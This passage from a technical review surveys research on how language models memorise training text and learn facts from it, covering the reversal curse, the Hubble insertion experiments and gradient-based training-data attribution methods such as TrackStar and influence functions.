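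They trained a small model (124 million parameters) from scratch on only these biographies, until it had memorised them well enough to complete almost every detail. They then fine-tuned it on many questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the same questions about the other half.

When each person had only one biography, with the sentences always in the same order, the model answered 9.7% of the questions correctly. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, probably because the date always came straight after the name. More repetition didn't help. A model over five times as large, trained on each biography 1,350 times, still failed. The results changed when the training data varied:

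| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| Five in different words, all in the standard order | 41% |
| Five with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five in different words and different orders | 96.6% |

Changing the order of the sentences helped more than changing the words. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that this is because a model trained on a fixed text can predict each detail from the details before it. It learns, in effect, that someone born on 2 October 1996 who studied at MIT works at Meta, which doesn't help when the question gives only the person's name. If the order keeps changing, the name is the only clue that is always available, so the model learns to link each detail to the name.

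Variation wasn't always necessary. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half the people into the training data from the start, the model answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography. The training mix was unusual, since questions made up 80% of the entries.

Varied descriptions of some people could also make facts about other people usable. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, the "celebrities", to the training data with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about these celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books instead didn't have this effect, so the extra text had to resemble the biographies.

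Web text describes many people in many ways, so a model trained on it may be able to answer questions about an obscure poet after seeing a single biography. Finding only one statement of a fact in the training data is therefore not evidence that the model can only recite that statement.

Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that a model that has memorised text word for word "may never be fine-tuned to extract knowledge". *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) reports a counterexample, in which models learned to generalise from facts they had memorised by rote. The models memorised the facts using an artificial "key token" that connected the parts of each fact. A second stage of training taught them to treat the token as if it were a meaningful prompt. The more thoroughly they had memorised the facts, the better they generalised. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the key token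 gave every fact the same simple form, while Allen-Zhu and Li's model had to find each fact within a longer text.

### Facts that work in only one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found a failure that persisted even when the wording of the training text varied. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", with 30 paraphrases of each. The name came first in every paraphrase of some facts, and the description came first in every paraphrase of others.

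When the description came first in training, the largest GPT-3 model supplied the correct name for 96.7% of descriptions. When the name came first, it supplied the correct description for 50% of names, partly because a description is harder to match exactly. Tested in the opposite direction to training, it scored 0.1% and 0% respectively. The model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the dataset, so it had not learned the reverse fact even weakly. Including some other facts in both directions, to show the model that such statements are reversible, didn't help, and neither did a larger dataset.

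The model had trouble with facts stored in its weights, not with logic. If the prompt contains "A is B", a model such as GPT-4 can easily work out that B is A.

Berglund and colleagues looked for the same problem in real facts by asking GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named a parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI can check how often the training data states each fact in each direction, and because a parent's name may also belong to other people.

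*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping the two halves of a statement can produce a question that the original fact doesn't answer. For example, Coetzee was born in Cape Town, but "Who was born in Cape Town?" has many correct answers. "Who wrote *Disgrace*?" is a fairer reversal of "Coetzee wrote *Disgrace*" because it has only one.

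The failure probably comes from how models train. Predicting the next token in "Coetzee wrote *Disgrace*" teaches a model to produce the title after the name, but doesn't require it to produce the name after the title. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model. Training in one direction leaves the weights needed for the reverse at zero, so the correct answer scores no higher than any wrong one, as Berglund and colleagues had observed.

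If so, the remedy is to train the model to predict the name. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) train models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. The sentence about *Abyssal Melodies* would also appear as "*Abyssal Melodies* of composer the is Uriah Hawthorne". With the same amount of computation, their models did far better on reversal tasks than models trained in the usual way.

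Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested another remedy. They preceded each sentence with a copy that had some words blanked out, so the model had to learn to fill the gaps. Ordinary training still gave reversal scores near 0%. Training with gaps raised the score to 99.5% on artificial symbols, 45% on invented celebrities and 16.7% on comparisons between nonsense words. When the gaps never covered the name that answers the reverse question, the score fell back to 0%.

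Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the model's internal states for the two directions and found little sign that it stored them as one fact. The model seemed to have learned each direction separately, so a model that answers in both directions may just have learned the fact twice. However, their tests could detect only simple (linear) relationships, and a more complicated connection is possible.

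### Adding facts during pretraining

Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models only on biographical data, and Berglund and colleagues added facts after pretraining. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, added facts during pretraining. They took saved versions of OLMo with 1 and 7 billion parameters, continued pretraining on Dolma, and replaced small parts of the data with passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars.

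Each of the 120 passages came with 15 unfinished sentences that tested three depths of learning. Five repeated the passage word for word, five paraphrased a sentence from it, and the five deepest required combining several of its sentences. The researchers measured the log probability of the correct ending after every training step. The model saw some passages only once and others ten times, either in the same words or in ten different paraphrases, with 100 steps between showings.

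Every time the model trained on a passage, the correct endings became more likely at all three depths, but the increase then began to fade. It was largest for the original wording, smaller for paraphrases and smallest for endings that required combining sentences. When the model trained on paraphrases, it learned the original wording and new wordings almost equally well.

To measure forgetting, Chang and colleagues calculated how much of the improvement remained t steps after its peak:

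share retained = (L_t − L_before) / (L_peak − L_before)

L is the log probability of the correct ending, and L_before is its value before the model first trained on the passage. If L rises from −10 to −6 and later falls to −9, the model has retained a quarter of the improvement. The retained share fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of t, so the model lost about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000.

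This may explain why models have trouble with rare facts. Suppose the effect of one document disappears after 10,000 steps. A fact that appears every 1,000 steps will build up, but one that appears every 20,000 steps will fade completely before each repeat, however long training lasts. Chang and colleagues call the longest interval at which a fact can still build up the learnability threshold. The threshold is a hypothesis that depends on extending the straight line well beyond the steps they measured. If forgetting slows more than the line implies, even rare facts could build up a little.

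Repeated passages produced larger immediate gains than paraphrases, even on the deeper tests, but the model generally forgot what it had learned from them faster. By the end of the experiment, the two methods had produced similar improvements. The difference in forgetting is clear for the version of OLMo trained on 500 billion tokens, but not for the one trained on 1.5 trillion. The second version forgot paraphrased sentences at the same rate after either method, and it forgot the sentences in the deepest test slightly faster after training on paraphrases. Varied wording therefore may not always make facts last longer.

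The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each passage than the smaller one. But models that had already trained on more text did not learn new facts any more effectively. Chang and colleagues suggest that long training helps mainly because the model encounters more facts and encounters them more often.

These tests measured probabilities rather than answers. Training on a passage about a Martian government could make the passage's words more likely in any sentence on that subject, so part of the gain on the deepest test may come from familiarity with the topic rather than inference.

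### Hubble

*Hubble*, the most extensive experiment with known passages, trained models in pairs. Each pair has a standard model, trained on English web text, and a "perturbed" model, trained on the same text with extra passages inserted. The eight main models cover every combination of two model sizes (1 and 8 billion parameters) and two amounts of training text (100 and 500 billion tokens).

The insertions include excerpts from books and Wikipedia, biographies of invented people, court records, chat logs and test questions. The researchers chose at random how many times each text would appear, usually 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They also removed 7,540 documents from the web text that matched an insertion. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

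This design takes much less compute than training hundreds of models to measure counterfactual memorisation, because researchers can test thousands of texts in one model. The texts that were never inserted serve as controls. The design works only if the insertions don't affect one another much, so the researchers trained three more models with only one category of insertion each, and got nearly the same results. The project used about 200,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $400,000 at $2 an hour.

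**Repetition.** One test compares the probabilities that a model gives to inserted texts and to controls. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen inserted text is more probable, per token, than a randomly chosen control, so 0.5 means that the model shows no sign of having seen the insertions. These are the scores for the models trained on 500 billion tokens:

| Copies in training | Little-read books, 1B model | Little-read books, 8B model | Biographies, 1B model | Biographies, 8B model |
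|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The standard 8B model, which was not trained on any of these texts, scored between 0.49 and 0.55 on the same comparisons. A single copy therefore had almost no effect that this test could detect. The larger model needed fewer copies for detection. The biographies were also easier to detect than the book passages, perhaps because they all follow one template and so vary less, which makes the effect easier to see.

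How many copies it takes to memorise a text also depends on how memorisation is measured. For the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage made the passage measurably more predictable, but the model began to reproduce passages exactly only at 16 copies.

**Dilution.** The training data for the 100-billion-token and 500-billion-token perturbed models contained the same insertions the same number of times. The model trained on more text memorised them less on nearly every test. This fits Chang and colleagues' results, since the copies were further apart in the larger corpus, which gave the model more time to forget each one. It also makes raw document counts hard to compare between corpora, because sixteen copies in the Pile may have quite a different effect from sixteen in the much larger Dolma 3.

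Six further 1-billion-parameter models each received all the insertions in one part of training. When the insertions came only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised them. Versions saved during training show that memorisation rose while the insertions were being made and declined once they stopped. Insertions in the last quarter were memorised more strongly than the same insertions spread evenly through training.

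This seems to contradict Biderman and colleagues' finding that a passage's place in Pythia's training order didn't affect whether the model memorised it. But the Hubble researchers moved every copy of a text at once. Many of the passages Pythia memorised probably occur throughout the Pile, so the position of any one copy would matter little.

The researchers also took pairs of sentences with the same meaning, mostly from news stories, Wikipedia and online questions, and inserted one from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. They then checked which sentence the model gave a higher probability. Because the choice was random, a general preference for simpler or more natural sentences would favour the inserted one only half the time. In this test, four copies were enough for the models to start preferring the sentence they had seen.

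### Whether the Hubble biographies became facts

*Hubble* uses invented biographies to test whether models learned more than wording. Each biography gives a person's nationality, birthplace, university, birth date, email address, occupation and a long identification number, always in that order. The researchers asked for one detail at a time and varied how much of the biography they put in the prompt.

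If the prompt contained everything before the missing detail, the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens was almost always right after 16 copies of the biography. If the prompt contained only the person's name, accuracy was much lower. When it contained the name and nationality, accuracy was mostly lower for details that came later in the biography. The contrast was clearest for the identification number, which the models could write out when given the rest of the biography but not when given the name alone. Allen-Zhu and Li saw the same pattern in much smaller models, and this result extends it to models trained on ordinary web text.

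The researchers then trained two models on paraphrased biographies. GPT-4.1 mini rewrote each biography as many times as it was due to appear, and a program checked that every detail was still there. When given all the rest of the original biography, the 8B model trained on paraphrases chose the correct missing detail 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the model trained on exact copies. But when given only a name, it did better than the other model at high numbers of repetitions, because the varied wording had made the facts easier to recall without the original text.

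The advantage depended on model size and the kind of test. The 1B model trained on paraphrases could often choose the right detail from a list but couldn't produce it unaided.

Models trained on reworded questions from the MMLU exam, with their answers, scored no better than chance on the originals. These models may have been too weak to benefit, as a standard 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens scored only 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. In stronger models, Spiesberger and colleagues found that semantic duplicates did raise scores on some tests.

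Recitation can even cause wrong answers. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences in which a small change reverses the answer. The researchers inserted only one sentence from each pair, with its correct answer, into the training data. On the other sentence, the perturbed models did worse than on questions they had never seen in any form, presumably because they gave the answer they had memorised. For some questions, accuracy in a new format also fell as the number of training copies in the original format increased.

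### How a passage becomes a usable fact

Together, these experiments suggest how a model might learn Coetzee's birthplace from a biography. The first time it trains on the biography, the words "Cape Town" become slightly more likely after the words that precede them. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that the answer also becomes a little more likely in other wordings. So the model can start learning the fact before it has memorised the passage, but it learns the wording faster. If it then trains for long enough without seeing another mention of Coetzee's birthplace, both increases fade.

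If the same biography appears repeatedly in training, the model can use everything in the passage to predict "Cape Town", including the date before it and the rhythm of the sentence. It can then complete the text, but it may fail to answer "Where was Coetzee born?" because the question leaves out most of the clues it relies on.

Other biographies remove those clues by mentioning his birthplace in different contexts. One might give it straight after his name, another after his Nobel Prize and a third in a paragraph about his schooldays. The most reliable clue they share is that each is about Coetzee and where he was born. Linking the city to his name therefore improves the model's predictions on all of them, rather than only on the one that contains a particular sentence.

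Biographies of other writers can speed this up. The model learns from them that a name is a good guide to a birthplace, and it learns from texts with questions and answers how to respond when someone asks. This is probably why the celebrities' biographies in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment helped the model answer questions about people with only one biography. The documents that made an answer about Coetzee possible may therefore include some that don't mention him, and a search for his name would miss those.

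The model still learns the link in only one direction, from the name to the fact. To answer "Who wrote *Disgrace*?", it needs text in which the title comes before the author, such as a review. A model that can state a fact also can't necessarily reason with it. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, each passage helped least with endings that required combining sentences. They also cite a follow-up by Allen-Zhu and Li, which found that models can't effectively manipulate the knowledge they pick up in pretraining.

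GPT-3 trained on 30 paraphrases of a fact could answer new questions in one direction but none in the other, so failure on a reversed question is not evidence that a model recited its answer to the original one. A prompt with only the name is a better test of whether the model has stored the fact independently of its text, provided that the model can't guess the answer from the name. In the Hubble biography of Dora Sloan, for instance, it could guess part of the email address, which begins with "dora".

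### What small models and invented facts leave uncertain

Allen-Zhu and Li's main experiments used models with 124 to 302 million parameters, trained only on biographies, with each biography repeated hundreds of times. A model trained on the web encounters most documents far fewer times, but its training data also includes many other texts about people, places and questions. The celebrity experiment suggests that this background could make a single wording of a fact enough. It is unknown how many wordings a frontier model needs, so the figure of five from the biography experiments shouldn't be treated as a rule.

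The Hubble models are closer to real ones, but the largest has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3. Larger models memorised texts after fewer copies, but larger corpora reduced the effect of each copy. The experiments don't show how these two effects would balance in a model with far more parameters and training data.

Invented facts are also unusually isolated. Real facts help predict one another. For example, a writer's name, language and university are all clues to the writer's birthplace. Even the standard Hubble models, which were not trained on any of the biographies, could often guess a person's nationality from the name. Such connections may make real facts easier to learn than invented ones, but they make it harder to tell whether a model has learned a fact or guessed it.

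The reversal curse shows how much test results can depend on the training data. A model as large as GPT-3 almost completely failed to reverse invented facts, so size alone doesn't solve the problem. Yet in Calderon and colleagues' tests on real facts, GPT-5 was only somewhat worse at reverse questions than at direct ones. GPT-5 may be better at reversing facts, or its training data may have stated most of them in both directions. Only someone who controls or can search that data could determine which explanation is right.

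## Estimating which training documents changed the answer

Experiments with planted facts show how training text can affect a model, but they don't identify the documents behind one particular answer from a model that already exists. That is a causal question: how would the answer's probability change if the developers had left a given document out? The effect of document d is

effect of d = log p(answer, after training on everything) − log p(answer, after training on everything except d)

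A positive value means the document made the answer more likely. Counterfactual memorisation measures a similar difference by training hundreds of small models. Gradient-based methods try to estimate it from a single training run.

### From one training step to a dot product

The gradient of a text is a list with one number for every weight in the model. Each number gives how fast the text's log probability rises as that weight increases. In its simplest form, training on a document moves the weights a small distance along the document's gradient:

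new weights = old weights + η × g(document)

Here g is the gradient and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. To estimate the effect on an answer, multiply the change in each weight by the answer's gradient for that weight, and add up the results:

change in log p(answer) ≈ η × g(answer) · g(document)

The simplest estimate of a document's influence is the dot product of two gradients. Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradient for the answer "Cape Town" to the question about Coetzee's birthplace is (2, 1). If a biography of Coetzee has the gradient (1, 2), the dot product is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. With a learning rate of 0.01, training on the biography once raises the answer's log probability by about 0.04, which would raise a probability of 50% to about 52%.

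The gradients change during training, so a method called TracIn adds up the dot products from several checkpoints. Wang and colleagues' gradient check for distributional memorisation used a similar sum.

### What influence functions add

A dot product describes one step and ignores how the rest of the training data would respond to it. Influence functions, which come from the statistics of the 1970s, try to include that response. They assume that training has found the weights with the lowest average loss, where the loss is the negative log probability of the training text. Removing one of N documents moves that lowest point slightly. If the loss rises steeply when a weight changes, the other documents hold that weight in place and the removal hardly moves it. The estimated effect is

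effect of d ≈ (1/N) × g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(d)

H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the loss for every pair of weights. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight changes that would sharply increase the loss on the other documents.

To continue the example, suppose the loss curves four times as sharply for the first weight as for the second, and the two weights don't interact. The correction then divides the first product by 4 and leaves the second alone:

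| Document | Gradient | Dot product | Cosine similarity | With curvature correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography of Coetzee | (1, 2) | 4 | 0.8 | 2/4 + 2 = 2.5 |
| Long page of travel advertisements | (6, −3) | 9 | 0.6 | 12/4 − 3 = 0 |
| Page that wrongly gives his birthplace as Durban | (−1, −2) | −4 | −0.8 | −2/4 − 2 = −2.5 |

The travel page has the highest dot product only because its gradient is large. Cosine similarity ignores gradient size, and the curvature correction removes the page's apparent influence altogether. The page with the error has a negative score because training on it makes the right answer less likely.

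For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian would have 64 billion billion entries, so every practical method approximates it. K-FAC approximates each layer's curvature separately, using two much smaller tables, and EK-FAC refines this approximation. Other methods first compress the gradients with random projections, which roughly preserve their dot products.

The assumptions are also doubtful, because developers rarely train language models all the way to a minimum, and the loss can curve downwards in some directions (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026, *Under the Influence*). The usual repairs change what the formula estimates. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) cites evidence that practical influence functions can track a quantity other than the effect of retraining without the document. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025)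 offers a partial defence by deriving influence functions as a limiting case of following a change through all of training, without assuming a simple bowl-shaped loss.

### The first tests on facts

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) began research on tracing facts this way in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. They fine-tuned a small model, mT5, on Wikipedia sentences labelled with the facts they state. For facts the model had learned during fine-tuning, they checked whether each method ranked the sentences stating the fact above a few hundred others. They scored each method by its mean reciprocal rank. A method gets 1 on a question if its top sentence states the fact, 1/2 if the first such sentence comes second, and so on, and these scores are averaged over all questions.

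BM25, the keyword formula that OLMoTrace uses to rank documents, scored 0.78 without any access to the model. The best version of TracIn scored 0.62, and comparing the model's internal representations of the sentences scored 0.64. On invented facts, where the same name could appear as "4-entity" or "entity-IV", TracIn scored 1.00 and BM25 0.88. BM25's lead on real facts therefore probably depended heavily on shared words.

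Akyürek and colleagues also identified a problem they called saturation. Once a model predicts a fact with near certainty, the gradient for that fact is close to zero. Documents that state the fact then get low scores, even if the model learned it from them.

### TrackStar

Google DeepMind researchers were the first to apply a gradient method to the whole pretraining corpus of a model with billions of parameters. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (a different group from the Chang and colleagues who added facts to OLMo's training) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a web corpus of 160 billion tokens. They then searched all 365 million passages for the ones that most influenced its predictions on 5,415 facts. Their method, TrackStar, works in four steps:

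1. It calculates each passage's gradient and divides every number by the typical size of the gradient for that weight, so that a few volatile weights don't dominate.
2. It compresses the result to 65,536 numbers with a random projection.
3. It applies a curvature correction, estimated partly from the test questions. This plays down whatever the questions have in common, such as the phrase "is located in the following country".
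4. It scales all the gradients to the same length, so the final score is a cosine similarity.

The researchers judged the top ten passages for each fact in two ways. They used a language model to check whether the passages stated the fact. They also ran a "tail-patch" test, in which they trained the finished model for one more step on a single passage and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer.

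| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | Average change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko (text embeddings) | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | 1.5% | +0.04% |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.252 | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability 2.5 times as much. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, even the sentences labelled as stating the fact had less effect (+0.52%) than those TrackStar chose (+0.90%).

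Many of the passages TrackStar selects contain only part of the fact. For the prediction that the runner Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a political scientist called Alemayehu Mariam. For the country of the Munich Symphony Orchestra, the top passage was a record listing for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. Chang and colleagues suggest that such passages make certain answers more likely in general, or support guesses based on names. Other passages give information from which the answer can be inferred, such as a man's birth in Amsterdam when the question asks for his native language. Some are irrelevant, such as the top passage for Cadillac's home city, Detroit, which was an advertisement for a podcast about comics.

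The tail-patch test measures how one more training step on a passage would change the finished model. It doesn't measure how the model would have turned out without that passage, so the results don't show that these passages taught the model its answers. The test also favours TrackStar, because a gradient at the final weights is designed to predict the effect of such a step. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) makes the related point that the examples that most influenced a model in the past aren't necessarily the best ones to train it on next. For example, once a model reliably gives Coetzee's birthplace, training it on another biography will add little, even if it learned the answer from earlier biographies.

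The passages TrackStar selected were more likely to state the fact when the model was larger or had trained for longer. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that better models rely more on passages that state their answers.

### Factual answers and reasoning

A month later, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used EK-FAC to compare factual questions with simple maths problems. They studied two Command R models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on its responses to 40 factual questions and 40 maths problems, such as finding the slope of a line between two points. They then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer:

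| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Maths problems with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

(The paper counts two maths problems for the smaller model, but two out of 40 is 5%, not 7.4%.) The larger model's factual figure may be lower because it was given more obscure questions, such as what year Yale's Beinecke Library opened.

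For maths, the influential documents often explained the method. Code or formulas for calculating a slope appeared in the 100 most influential documents for 16 of the 20 slope problems with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced one slope problem also tended to influence the others, whereas the factual questions mostly depended on different documents. Relative to the amount of information in the response, individual documents usually had less influence on the maths answers than on the factual ones.

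Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures and weren't retrieving solutions. The main weakness is that the 5 million documents contain only 2.5 billion tokens, a small sample of the training data, so more influential documents may be missing. But the sample did contain answers to steps in at least 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, in documents that didn't rank among the 500 most influential. They also checked EK-FAC by removing documents from a fine-tuning dataset and retraining. Removing the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered accuracy more than removing random ones.

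Like Wang and colleagues' gradient check, a document's influence on a factual answer doesn't show whether the model memorised the document's sentences or learned a fact from them.

### Comparing the estimates with retrained models

The usual check on gradient methods is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers retrain a model on many random subsets of its training data. For each subset, they add up the estimated effects of its documents to predict how well the retrained model will do on a test passage. The score is the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual results. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 subsets, each with half the training data.

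Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, ran this test on GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, with 50 test passages and 400 retrained models:

| Method | What it uses | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step of training | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

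The methods that can handle pretraining corpora therefore did poorly, at least on this small fine-tuned model. The score tests sums over large sets of documents, so a method with a low score may still rank an important document near the top, but there is little reason to trust the exact order of its list.

MAGIC is so accurate because it tracks each document's effect through all of training. It gives every training document a weight, where 1 means normal use and 0 means removal, and calculates how the answer's probability would respond to a slight change in each weight. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) calls this set of responses the metagradient.

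The calculation takes a lot of compute. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) reports that every question requires a pass forwards and backwards through the entire training process. The calculation also needs the model's intermediate states, so researchers who have only the final weights can use it only on their own fine-tuning. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports metagradients for models with up to 2 billion parameters. Quirke and colleagues went up to 7 billion parameters, but only for fine-tuning a small add-on to the model, using 130 million tokens of mostly biosecurity text. When they removed the 10% of tokens that MAGIC ranked highest and retrained, the loss on a biosecurity test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after removing random tokens.

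MAGIC predicts the outcome of one particular training run. But as Mlodozeniec and colleagues stress, training twice on the same data can produce different models, because the starting weights and the order of the documents vary. *f-INE* (2025) found that scores from influence functions, TracIn and a related method, TRAK, were inconsistent when the order of the training data changed. If a document raises the probability of "Cape Town" in one run and lowers it in the next, estimating its average effect or range of effects makes more sense than looking for a single true value.

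### Removing the sentences that state a fact

Sindlinger and colleagues used retraining to test whether gradient methods find the sentences that teach a model a fact. They trained one GPT-2-sized model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that mention both halves of a fact, such as "Warsaw" and "Poland". They also removed sentences that mention only one half, unless that name was very common. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions that had about 32 options on average, and a model had to answer correctly in three different wordings.

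Of the 3,221 facts with enough support in the corpus, the first model got 20.5% right, or about 660. The second model got 261 of those wrong, so it still got about 400 right despite the deletions. Some of those answers were probably guesses, and the filter must have missed some mentions. The second model also got some facts right that the first had got wrong, perhaps because the deletions had removed competing answers.

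For the 261 facts that did depend on the deleted sentences, at most 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences per fact mentioned both halves of the fact. With K-FAC, 66% mentioned only one, such as Paris without France. Very short fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." also ranked high, because scaling all gradients to the same length gives a single name in a short text more weight. These sentences may have helped the model, for instance by making a common answer more likely, but a user looking for the source of a fact would mostly get sentences that don't state it.

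### Why repetition hides the evidence

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, investigated why gradient methods miss documents that state a fact. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns the same value, and varied how many documents taught each one. As that number rose from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents recovered fell from about 90% to under 10% for TRAK and from 70% to 45% for EK-FAC. BM25 still performed well, partly because every function had a distinctive name.

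They found two causes. The first is a form of saturation within the training documents. If p is the probability that the model gives to a token, the token's ordinary gradient contains a factor of (1 − p):

ordinary gradient = (1 − p) × gradient of log(p / (1 − p))

If the model assigns 99% probability to "Cape Town" in a biography, the factor is 0.01, so the words that state the fact contribute almost nothing to the score. The other cause is that a document's score averages over all its tokens, most of which have nothing to do with the question.

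Yu and colleagues removed the (1 − p) factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one setting, with 50 documents per fact and misleading lookalikes, a plain dot product then recovered 100% of the correct documents, up from 1%. They also ran a retraining test on Akyürek and colleagues' benchmark of real facts. Deleting the documents that TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy by 40% with the corrected gradients and by 8% with the original version. For EK-FAC, the drop grew from 30% to 46%. Counting only the top tokens made little difference on this benchmark, so its benefit may depend on the kind of text.

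This is good evidence that some of the gap between gradient methods and BM25 comes from how researchers calculate the scores. But the experiments used fine-tuning, and a pretraining corpus such as Dolma contains far more competing text.

### Retraining OLMo

No gradient method has had a comparable test on the full training data of an OLMo model. Liu and colleagues built OLMoTrace around exact matching partly because influence functions take too much computation for trillions of tokens. TrackStar's index for C4 was 87 terabytes. At the same size per document, an index of the 3.2 billion documents behind OLMo 2 32B Instruct would need about 760 terabytes, and calculating the gradients would take about as much computation as a pass of training.

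Researchers who study OLMo therefore tend to start from text search. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) retrieves pretraining examples for OLMo 2 through an existing keyword index of Dolma 1.7. However, *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) identifies OLMo 2's pretraining data as a different collection, OLMo 2 Mix 1124, so a document in the index may not have been in the training data.

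Nadkarni and colleagues used retraining to test whether such searches find the documents that affect a model's answer. They went back to an early checkpoint of the OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, replaced selected documents in the next batch of data and repeated that part of training. They looked at facts the original model had first learned from that batch.

Replacing every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer lowered accuracy, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score for always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either one stopped the learning completely, but this changed 17% to 44% of the batch. The model may have relied on earlier batches, on chains of facts across documents, or on text about similar people and places.

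For exam questions, they replaced the 1,000 documents per question ranked highest by BM25, a keyword search method, or by an embedding model. Replacing BM25's choices lowered accuracy more in all six comparisons. On the science test SciQ, for example, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 90% to 48% with BM25 and to 59% with embeddings. Always choosing the most common answer would give 25%. Keyword search therefore finds some, but not all, of the documents that affect the answer.

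Chance also affected the results. Nadkarni and colleagues chose exam questions that the original checkpoint answered correctly, but models retrained on the unchanged data got only 78% to 90% of them right. Any estimate of a single document's effect has to be distinguishable from variation of this size.

### When similarity and influence disagree

For one answer, such as "Cape Town" for Coetzee's birthplace, similarity and influence can favour quite different texts. These are the results to expect from an accurate measure of each:

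| Training text | Similarity to the answer | Effect of removing only this text |
|---|---|---|
| One of 500 biographies that give Cape Town | High | Almost none, because 499 remain |
| The only page that states the fact | High | Large, unless the model can infer or guess the answer |
| A page that wrongly says he was born in Durban | High | "Cape Town" becomes slightly more likely |
| Questions and answers about other writers' birthplaces | Low | Possibly a small loss, if the model learned from them how to answer such questions |

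As with counterfactual memorisation, a score near zero for each of the 500 biographies doesn't mean the model could still give the answer if all of them were removed. Most gradient methods would miss their combined effect, because they estimate it by adding up the effects of the individual documents. To measure it, researchers would have to remove the whole group and retrain the model. A search by keyword or meaning is still the best way to decide which documents belong in the group.

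## What the model's internal states show about recitation and recall

Researchers can examine a model's internal states while it answers, without retraining it. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token. The last layer's activations determine the probabilities of the next token. If reciting a passage and recalling a fact produced different activations, or depended on different weights, researchers could use those differences to tell them apart.

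### What a linear probe can show

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, leaving the model itself unchanged. For a yes-or-no question, it calculates

probability of "yes" = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the activation vector, and training fits w and b to labelled examples. If the probe then labels new examples accurately, the activations must contain information that predicts the label.

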